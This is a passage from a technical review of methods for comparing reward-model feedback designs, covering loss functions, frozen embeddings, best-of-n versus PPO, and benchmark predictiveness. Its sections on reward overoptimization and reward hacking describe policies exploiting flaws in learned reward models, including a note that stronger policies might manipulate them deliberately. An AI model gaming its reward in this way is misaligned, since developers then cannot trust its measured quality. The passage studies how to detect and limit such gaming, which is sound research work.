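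A study of more than 12,000 runs compared the two objectives. It covered six base models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning) and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The number of labels varied from 5,000 to 40,000, and each setup was repeated with five random seeds. All the tests used best-of-500 sampling, because PPO would have required a separate policy for each run.

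The study also had six levels of label noise. A gold reward model supplied the labels, and its chance of naming the right winner depended on how far apart the two responses were:

P(correct label) = σ(β × |r(A) − r(B)|)

With β = 1, the label is right 55 per cent of the time for a gap of 0.2 and 95 per cent of the time for a gap of 3. Letting the error rate depend on the gap is more realistic than flipping labels at a uniform rate, as *AlpacaFarm* does. Across the six levels, between 5 and 38 per cent of labels were wrong.

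At β = 1, Sun and colleagues found that classification outperformed Bradley-Terry with every number of labels. Its performance also fell less as the noise increased. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Human labels on everyday instructions are probably noisier than that, judging by the crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm*, so the conditions that favour classification may be more common.

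However, the researchers used the same default configuration for both losses, which may need different settings. The advantage also seems to be small or absent with human labels. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) compares the two approaches on 8,000 human-labelled pairs from the same family of datasets, using a linear scorer on a frozen model. Training on pairs gave 61.5 per cent accuracy and training on single responses gave 60.8, a difference that chance could explain. Each study compares losses on a single set of pairwise judgements, so neither compares feedback designs.

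### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators normally choose between two answers to the same prompt. Neither loss requires the prompts to match, so Sun and colleagues also tried pairs from different prompts, such as one answer about kites and another about tax returns. This changes the annotator's task, so it fully counts as a test of feedback design.

Sun and colleagues argue for pairing answers to different prompts because these pairs tend to be further apart in quality and so easier to label. Suppose the answers to each prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 1. Annotators then label 67.5 per cent of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average quality also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, they label 72.5 per cent of mixed pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues proved that mixing prompts never lowers the average accuracy of the labels,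 provided that quality follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and that widening a gap helps annotators less when the gap is already large.

With 40,000 labels and β = 1, reward models trained on pairs from different prompts picked better answers on both datasets, and further tests on two other datasets gave consistent results. The labels on these pairs were more accurate, but that alone did not guarantee better picks, because a policy has to choose among answers to one prompt. The gain was largest when the two answers to a prompt were close in quality. When Sun and colleagues paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, same-prompt labels often produced a reward model that was hardly any use, while mixed pairs still worked well. When they paired the best answer with the worst, mixing prompts brought little benefit but did no obvious harm. Randomly chosen answers were about as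 close in quality as the middle-ranked ones, so a large gain from mixing prompts may be normal.

The weak point is the assumption, built into the simulated annotator, that for a given gap in quality, a kite answer and a tax answer are as easy to compare as two kite answers. People might find mixed pairs much harder, and in the example above the benefit disappears if β is about 30 per cent lower for those pairs. It is also unclear whether the gold scores are comparable across prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences, so training on same-prompt pairs does not force a reward model's scores for different prompts onto a common scale. The result would need a trial with people before it could justify redesigning a human annotation project.

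### Features that the network can't learn

Training on frozen embeddings improves statistical validity, in König and colleagues' terms. But all the runs in the annotation study used embeddings from Gemma 2B, so the variation across its five seeds comes only from the small network and its data. The study doesn't show how much the results would change with another embedding.

A frozen embedding also fixes in advance which features of an answer the reward model can use. In a hypothetical case, a researcher wants to know whether annotators should just choose the better answer or also highlight false statements. The answers differ in whether they are friendly and whether they are accurate, and accuracy counts twice as much, but the embedding records only friendliness.

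| Answer | Friendly | Accurate | True quality | Score from the frozen embedding | Score if training adds accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the frozen embedding, both designs lead to the same reward model. It orders three of the six pairs correctly, ties on two and gets B and C the wrong way round, so its accuracy is 67 per cent if a tie counts as half. With fine-tuning, the model could learn to recognise false statements from the highlights, and it would order all six pairs correctly. The frozen experiment would show no difference between the designs, and the researcher would reject highlighting because it takes longer. Collins and colleagues suspected a similar gap in their frozen image embeddings.

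In the theory behind the method, Sun and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry network on embeddings converges to the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward is a function of the embedding. That assumption fails in the example because A and C have the same embedding but different quality.

Richer features don't always help, however. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts:

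avoidable loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical, and the agreement cost comes from cycles in people's pooled choices. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the embedding can't distinguish A from C, the model has to predict an even split between them. An embedding that separates all three avoids this, but no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. In experiments with real preference data, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss with an embedding of intermediate size. Average ratings can't form a cycle, so changing the embedding could affect comparisons and ratings differently.

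Sun and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say fine-tuning can do better when labels are plentiful and clear, and that cheaper computing may make their approach obsolete. They also call for general-purpose embeddings made for reward modelling. Better embeddings would have fewer missing features, but experiments that keep them frozen still couldn't show whether a feedback design teaches the model new ones.

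### Frozen and fine-tuned models side by side

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary embeddings leave out. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that linear scorers on frozen models reach about 60 to 62 per cent accuracy on Anthropic's human preference data. Since annotators agree with each other on only about 63 per cent of this data, the paper attributes the limit to noisy labels rather than the scorer. But a scorer's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree. If each annotator independently picks the better answer 75.5 per cent of the time, two of them agree on 0.755² + 0.245² = 63 per cent of pairs, and a perfect reward model would match 75.5 per cent of labels. The ceiling is as low as 63 per cent only if annotators are unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs and choose at random on the rest.

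Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, provide the closest thing to a direct check. They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on different numbers of pairwise labels. In one version they froze the language model and trained only a small scoring network, and in the other they fine-tuned both. They tested accuracy on held-out pairs from the same data and on HHH-Alignment, a set of unfamiliar questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness:

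| Training labels | Same data, frozen | Same data, fine-tuned | HHH-Alignment, frozen | HHH-Alignment, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2% | 66.1% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 73.4% |

Reward models trained on frozen embeddings gained much less from extra feedback than fine-tuned models did, so a developer who relied on them would have stopped collecting labels far too early. Going from 8,000 to 400,000 labels raised the score on the same data by 6.0 points with fine-tuning but only 1.6 points with frozen embeddings. That test used 8,000 pairs, which puts the standard error of each score at about half a point. On HHH-Alignment, the extra labels raised the score by 8.3 points with fine-tuning and lowered it by 2.4 points with frozen embeddings, though the drop may be noise because the test is small.

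*Reusing Embeddings* found the same pattern, but only for one task. On the helpfulness data, a fine-tuned Gemma 2B gained more from additional and cleaner labels than the small models did and ended up ahead. On the harmlessness data, the small models kept up throughout. They were also as good or better when labels were few or very noisy, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that their frozen model led on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 labels.

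Training choices can work by changing the features. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models with three methods of learning from a weaker model's labels, then froze each model's features and fitted the same kind of linear scorer to them. The best method's features gave 4.12, 4.89 and 0.92 points more accuracy than the simplest method's on three datasets. An experiment that froze the features from the start would have missed these differences.

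Researchers cannot correct for freezing by a fixed amount, because its effect can vary with model size and test data. *GRAM* (2025) reports that freezing some of a reward model's parameters raised its RewardBench score by 2.6 points at eight billion parameters but produced no similar gain at three billion. Freezing also lowered the larger model's score by 1.4 points on data similar to its training set.

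None of these studies ranks several kinds of feedback with both frozen and fine-tuned models. Until a study does, researchers can at least repeat a frozen experiment with different embeddings. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of reward models for image captions, found that the signals a linear scorer picked up depended on both the training pairs and the layer of the frozen model that supplied the embedding. If a ranking of feedback designs changes from one layer to the next, it reflects the embedding more than the feedback. A ranking that holds across layers is more credible, unless one of the designs is meant to teach the model something no layer contains.

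## Best-of-n sampling as a substitute for reinforcement learning

Most of the language experiments described so far used a reward model to choose among finished outputs instead of to train a policy. Bansal and colleagues chose from 64 answers, Sun and colleagues from 500, and Lightman and colleagues from up to 1,860 solutions. Their results apply to RLHF only if the feedback design that performs best under best-of-n sampling also performs best when a policy is trained against the scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic comparison of the two methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and many later studies have copied their set-up.

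### A reward model in place of people

Collecting enough human judgements to track true quality while a policy is being optimized would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had built it for its early assistant InstructGPT. A smaller policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10 per cent for testing. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimized against each by best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Lightman and colleagues later used a large reward model in much the same way to label steps in mathematical solutions.

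One riddle in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest under a learned reward model with 12 million parameters, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, a description of a tornado scored highest, which raised the learned score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic, but gold scores averaged over many prompts rose and then fell along a smooth curve as the number of answers increased.

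### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Researchers measure the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the one it started from:

KL = average of log(new probability / old probability), over outputs of the new policy

If every output of the new policy is twice as likely as it was under the old policy, the KL is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 nats.

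For best-of-n, the KL depends only on n. Let u be the share of possible outputs that a given output outscores. For a single random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with density 1. For the best of n draws, the density is n × u^(n−1), so

KL = average of log(n × u^(n−1)) = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The KL is about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each additional nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

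Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula is only an upper bound. If a policy gives only two answers, each half the time, best-of-1,000 almost always returns the better one, so the true KL is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9. The formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. For n = 1,000, the error stays below 0.02 nats if no output has a probability above one in 100 million. Answers of several sentences usually meet this condition, but one-word answers don't.

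### Two curves and a rank reversal

Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gain R in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The values of α and β differ between methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

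They connect α and β to different faults in the reward model. Random noise in the scores lowers α because selection partly favors outputs that scored too high by chance. If noise and true quality are normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any rise in the learned score reflects better quality. β comes mostly from outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which can be true in its training data but not for the very long answers that optimization finds.

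Feedback designs could differ in both respects. Suppose design A asks for overall choices, which give clean labels but teach the reward model to favour length. Design B asks for attribute scores, which are noisier but less tied to length. Let α = 1.0 and β = 0.25 for A, and α = 0.8 and β = 0.10 for B:

| n | KL | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
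| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.53 |

The curves cross at d = 1.33, or n of about 15, where 1.0 − 0.25d = 0.8 − 0.10d. A researcher who used best-of-4 would choose A, even though B is far better under strong optimization. The company in the first section, which tested its designs with best-of-16, would see a tie.

These numbers are invented, and Gao and colleagues used pairwise labels throughout, so their data don't show whether the curves for different feedback designs cross in this way. For reinforcement learning, they were able to fit every size of reward model with the same α and let only β vary. Two such curves meet at d = 1, after one nat, and don't cross again, so reward models that differ only in size should keep their order beyond that point. Nobody has measured whether reward models trained on different kinds of feedback also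 share an α.

A pool of 1,000 outputs per prompt is enough to estimate the result for every n up to 1,000, so checking whether the two designs' curves cross takes little compute. A researcher can plot both designs over that range and see whether the gap is closing. But Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that no pool can guarantee that a rising curve will keep rising once n exceeds the pool's size.

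### Too little data and too small a policy

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Guessing gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 on average, and four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684. With 8,000 different comparisons, it fell to 0.655. An experiment that gives each feedback design 1,000 labels could therefore show a tie because neither reward model has learned anything. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones before they began to improve, though the paper mentions that this contradicted some other results within OpenAI. Newer base models may need fewer labels. A researcher can rule the problem out by checking that each reward model clearly beats chance on held-out pairs.

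The results on policy size are more encouraging for small experiments. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold score. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between learned and gold scores was nearly the same. An experiment with a small policy might therefore show fairly well when a reward model starts to fail, but overestimate how much the reward model helps. This evidence comes from only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

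### Equal scores instead of equal distances

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. One reason is that training can change a policy in ways unrelated to quality. If a policy used to open 1 per cent of its answers with "Certainly" and now always does, that change alone adds log 100 = 4.6 nats of KL, as much as best-of-270 sampling.

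The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the learned score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher learned score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but later peaked at a higher gold score. A researcher who wants to imitate a training run should therefore choose the n that reaches the same learned score, not the same KL.

She has to do this separately for each reward model, because a higher learned score does not mean the reward model is better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models choosing from up to 405 answers. The answers chosen by the ordinary Bradley-Terry model had the highest learned scores and the lowest gold scores.

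In theory, the two methods converge for long outputs. The policy with the highest average score for a given KL is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(λ × score)

where λ depends on how much KL is allowed. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-n approaches this policy if tokens are independent of each other and the score is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the proof to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They measure the remaining difference per token, so the total difference between the two policies need not vanish. For a single-step output, they showed that the match is exact only if the scores follow one particular distribution, an exponential curve cut off at a maximum.

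These theorems offer limited practical reassurance because n must grow exponentially with output length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer needs an n of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a 1,000-token answer needs e⁵⁰. The theorems also describe the best possible policy, which a training run of limited length may not reach.

### When a perfect ranking trains slowly

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that this can slow training down a great deal. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that a policy usually produces, the policy improves slowly, however accurate the order. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

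(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

Suppose two reward models rank three equally likely answers correctly, one with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and the other with 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The second model's scores have a hundredth of the variance, which raises the minimum training time by a factor of 4.6. Rescaling the scores would fix this example, but it would not help a reward model that gives clearly different scores only to outputs the policy almost never produces.

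Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They compressed the gaps between a gold reward model's scores without changing their order. The compressed model would be perfect for best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning it raised the gold score more slowly than less accurate learned models did. The learned models in the experiment ordered only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own output pairs correctly. With longer training, learned models lose some of their advantage, because the gold score levels off sooner with them and may fall.

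Ratings and graded comparisons provide information about how much better one answer is than another. In best-of-n sampling, this information helps only where it changes the order of the scores, so two designs could tie even if they train policies at different speeds. This is a stronger reason to doubt best-of-n as a substitute for reinforcement learning than the difference in KL, because increasing n does not correct it.

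The same experiment also varied one part of the feedback design: whose outputs were labelled. A reward model trained only on other models' outputs correctly ordered 76.2 per cent of pairs of those outputs, but 58.7 per cent of pairs of the policy's own. One trained only on the policy's outputs correctly ordered 63.0 per cent of pairs from other models and 66.0 per cent from the policy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate only on other models' outputs trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. Best-of-n might reveal this fault, since it uses the policy's own outputs.

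Further tests compared four public reward models, and the one that raised the gold score the most varied by policy. Gao and colleagues' two policies overoptimized similarly, but policies that overoptimize at the same point can still need different reward models.

### Later tests of the set-up

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with open models, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. They also ran a version with 25 per cent of the labels flipped, as in *AlpacaFarm*. They tested two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. One used the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracted a penalty when the five disagreed. Under best-of-n, neither kind led to overoptimization up to n = 12,500. Under PPO, both did unless training included a small penalty for moving away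 from the starting policy. The ensembles did at least as well as single reward models under both methods, so best-of-n gave the correct ranking but made ensembles look like a more complete solution than they were under PPO.

Best-of-n sampling takes a lot of compute when n is large. Writing and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took Coste and colleagues about 700 GPU-hours, almost as much as one of the 768-GPU-hour PPO runs in *RewardBench 2*. The advantage of best-of-n is that researchers can reuse the answers, so they only need to score them again to test another feedback design.

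Other studies have found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning agree. *APLOT* (2025) reports that its new reward model did well in best-of-n with 3- and 7-billion-parameter policies, judged by a 27-billion-parameter gold model, and also improved policies trained with PPO. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes similar behaviour under both methods. Each paper tests whether its own reward model beats the alternatives, which is easier than ranking several close competitors.

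Overoptimization is also not inevitable, although the fitted best-of-n curve eventually turns down for any positive β. Gui and colleagues proved that quality can fall as n grows only if higher-scoring outputs are worse on average somewhere near the top of the score range. Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality never cause this, but errors with occasional extreme values do. Best-of-n selects from the top of the range more often as n grows, with the winner coming from the highest-scoring 1 per cent of outputs 4 per cent of the time at n = 4 and 47 per cent of the time at n = 64.

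Gui and colleagues then replaced the gold model with automatic checks of correctness. They tested each of 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on a programming task, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average. On that task, one reward model did best at n = 2, and three others made the results worse at every n above 1. On the other tasks, a comparison of feedback designs at n = 32 would mostly measure how well the reward models rank answers, because there is still little overoptimization at that n.

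Best-of-n with a fixed policy also imitates only one round of RLHF, whereas developers can collect new feedback on the improved policy and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance d in k rounds adds βd × log k to the gold score. Designs with a high β gain the most, so a design like A in the example above could regain its lead. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in a simulation with a gold model. Overoptimization decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

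Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide a recent check on policy size. They compared plain reinforcement learning with four methods meant to limit overoptimization, using Qwen2.5 policies of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. These are the shares of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's output to a reference:

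| Method | Summaries, 1.5B | Summaries, 3B | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO (stays close to familiar outputs) | 78.3% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO (penalises uncertain scores) | 58.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO (discounts fragile scores) | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

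For instructions, nine of the ten pairs of methods have the same winner at both policy sizes, but for summaries only three do, and BSPO drops from first place to last. Some of the reversals could be chance, since plain reinforcement learning and SignCert-PO are less than two points apart at both sizes and several results come from a single run. BSPO's fall is probably too large to be chance, but policy size may not be the cause, because the gold model also changed, from a reward model with 8 billion parameters for the smaller policies to GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its gold score, which a developer can't do when the true standard is human opinion.

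### What a gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues name two weaknesses of their gold model. First, it measures only how far the learned reward model departs from the labels, not how far the labels depart from what people want, for instance when annotators prefer an answer that only looks correct. Feedback designs may differ most in how well their labels match what people want, because marking each claim could expose a mistake that a quick overall choice would miss. Second, reward models tend to resemble each other. If the gold and learned models both overrate confident prose, the policy can exploit this without lowering the gold score.

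Some gold models are even further from human judgement. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) was trained partly on GPT-4's labels, which gives an advantage to methods that produce outputs GPT-4 tends to rate highly. A gold model is also learned, so when strong optimization produces outputs unlike any in its training data, its scores may be as unreliable as those of the reward model being tested. Automatic checks of correctness avoid this problem, but only for tasks that have a right answer.

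The main difficulty with using a gold model to compare kinds of feedback is that it gives each output one fixed score. Bansal and colleagues found that people's ratings and side-by-side choices disagreed on 59 per cent of pairs. Ratings and choices taken from the same gold scores cannot contradict each other, though rounding may turn a narrow win into a tie. Without added errors, unrounded ratings show both which output is better and by how much, while choices show only which is better. This gives ratings an advantage they may not have with people.

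## Reward-model benchmarks as predictors of trained models

Best-of-n sampling avoids the training run but still needs outputs from a policy. A benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and answers with known verdicts, needs no policy, and scoring a reward model on it takes minutes. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues concluded from such a test that ratings and comparisons were almost equally good. That conclusion holds for RLHF only if benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained policies. Malik and colleagues checked this for *RewardBench 2*, once with best-of-n sampling and once with PPO, and got conflicting results.

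### One good answer among four

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70 per cent are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. None of the prompts overlap with twenty tests that developers commonly use on finished policies, since overlap could make the benchmark seem to predict those tests better than it does.

In five of the domains (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and keeping to the question), each prompt has one good answer and three faulty ones. The reward model gets a point only if it scores the good answer highest, so guessing would earn 25 per cent. Prompts in the sixth domain have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. This is also the only domain in which the size of the gaps counts, and the gap between right and wrong answers should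 be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose the reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.4 and "brown" 1.1. The order is correct, but a policy would gain 0.6 by switching from "green" to "red" and only 0.3 by switching from "brown" to "green".

For the best-of-n check, 113 reward models each picked their highest-scoring answer out of 16 for each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual recall. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on demonstrations. The average quality of a reward model's picks correlated with its benchmark score at 0.87. Scores on the benchmark's factuality domain were the best predictor of that quality.

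The 0.87 correlation partly reflects the choice of policy. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but these got so many of their 16 answers right that using a reward model to choose among them made little difference, and results on the different tests no longer correlated. A developer whose policy already does well on such tests should expect a weaker correlation.

### Seventeen trained policies

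For the second check, they trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 reward models, all with eight billion parameters. Before this training, that model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A related model trained with DPO on similar preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
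| The same, but with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Trained only on prompts from another source | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The benchmark identified the reward models with flipped labels, and those models produced poor policies. Among the nine reward models in the first row, however, benchmark scores spanned 19 points, while the policies trained from them with PPO spanned only 1.2 points. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

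The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16, yet one of them raised the policy's average by just 0.4 points. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not close the gap. The mismatch between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy seems small, since they share a base model and tokenizer and differ only in how Meta and the Allen Institute trained them afterwards.

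With so few runs, the correlation between benchmark and PPO results depends almost entirely on which runs one counts. The published scores give these values:

| Runs included | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.72 |
| All except the three with flipped labels | −0.72 |
| The 12 with the same lineage and prompts | 0.88 |
| The nine of those with sound labels | −0.26 |

Most of the positive correlation comes from one reward model, which scored 6.1. Without it, the correlation across the other 16 runs is 0.21. The correlation of −0.26 for the last group comes from nine policies of nearly equal quality and is compatible with no relationship.

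Other benchmarks have the same weakness. Malik and colleagues also scored the 17 reward models on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE; Frick and colleagues, 2024). One part measures agreement with people's votes on chatbot answers, and the other measures whether a reward model can tell correct from incorrect answers to five existing tests. Across all 17 runs, scores on the two parts correlate with the PPO results at 0.89 and 0.78. Without the reward models with flipped labels, the correlations are −0.29 and −0.72.

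### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers to find out how the top-ranked reward model was trained and repeat that procedure on a model from their own policy's lineage, rather than download the top-ranked checkpoint. Some of their runs test this advice directly by applying one recipe, with the same two preference datasets, learning rate and single pass through the data, to two starting models. The two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 and 71.9 on the benchmark and produced policies averaging 54.5 and 55.8. The one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 67.9 and produced a policy averaging 60.4. Choosing a Llama checkpoint for its benchmark score, which was four or five points higher, would have lowered the policy's average by about five or six points.

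The recipe also includes the preference data. For reward models that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used identical settings, the results were as follows:

| Preference data | *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (two runs) | 60.0 and 59.1 | 53.6 and 53.0 | 59.5 and 60.3 |
| Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

The study comes closest to comparing feedback designs when it compares reward models trained on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 pairs from existing datasets, with those trained on Tulu, a set of 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. Skywork scores more than five points higher than Tulu on the benchmark but at least a point lower after PPO. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, which probably helped the Tulu reward models, and a run on Skywork's prompts might have favoured Skywork. But a developer always trains on a particular set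 of prompts, and the benchmark score doesn't take that choice into account.

Best-of-16 ranked the datasets as PPO did, but it predicted PPO results very poorly for the Llama-based reward models. The 16 answers came from the model that PPO started from, so these reward models could identify the policy's better outputs at the start of training. Either the gaps between their scores were unhelpful to PPO, or the scores became unreliable once training had changed the policy's outputs. The study tested neither explanation. It did find that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model could therefore have pulled the Tulu policy towards Llama's way of writing, though nobody has shown that this lowered the policy's scores.

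### Why a more accurate reward model can train more slowly

Benchmark accuracy, like best-of-n sampling, depends only on the order of the scores. The slow training that Razin and colleagues traced to small gaps between scores occurs when the *reward variance* is low:

variance = Σ p(y) × (r(y) − average score)²

Here p(y) is the probability that the policy generates output y, and the average is over the policy's outputs. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

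Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. Reward model A puts all three in the right order, and reward model B gets one of the three pairs wrong:

| Output | Score from A | Score from B | Probability under policy 1 | Probability under policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.4995 | 0.3 |
| Worst | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.4995 | 0.3 |

For policy 1, the variance is about 0.001 under A and 0.25 under B. For policy 2, it is about 0.235 under A and 0.17 under B.

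The reason this affects training is easiest to see in a simplified policy with one adjustable weight per output. Reinforcement learning then changes each weight at a rate of

p(y) × (r(y) − average score)

Under A, policy 1 has an average score of 0.011, so the weight on the middle output rises at a rate of 0.4995 × (0.02 − 0.011) = 0.0045. The weight on the best output rises even more slowly because the policy hardly ever produces it. Under B, the average score is 0.50, and the weight on the middle output rises at a rate of 0.25, more than 50 times as fast. B's mistake does no harm at first, because policy 1 almost never produces the best output and replacing the worst output with the middle one is an improvement. With enough training, A would produce the better policy, because B leads the policy to settle on the middle output. For policy 2, A is the better choice from the start, since it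 is more accurate and has higher variance.

A benchmark would rank A above B for every policy. Best-of-16 sampling from policy 1 would show almost a tie, because the best output appears in only 1.6 per cent of batches and both reward models pick the middle output in the rest. A short training run would rank B above A.

Rescaling the scores can change the result. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, normally divides scores by their spread within each group of outputs. If a group contains only the middle and worst outputs, the gap of 0.02 under A then counts as much as the gap of 1 under B. This rescaling helps only if the small gap reflects a real difference in quality. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for language models trained with GRPO.

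In their main experiment, they measured how far a gold reward model's score had risen after one pass through the training prompts, and correlated the rise with properties of the reward models:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in gold score |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.51 |
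| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative values come from only a handful of reward models, including the perfectly accurate one with compressed gaps, and the researchers say that the relationship depends on which reward models are included. The values therefore don't mean that accuracy is harmful. High variance alone is not enough for good training results either. Of the four public reward models the researchers tested on several policies, one based on Gemma 2B had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but the gold score did not rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate. In the simulated control tasks, a reward model's correlation with the true reward also barely predicted how well agents performed.

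### Two earlier experiments on accuracy

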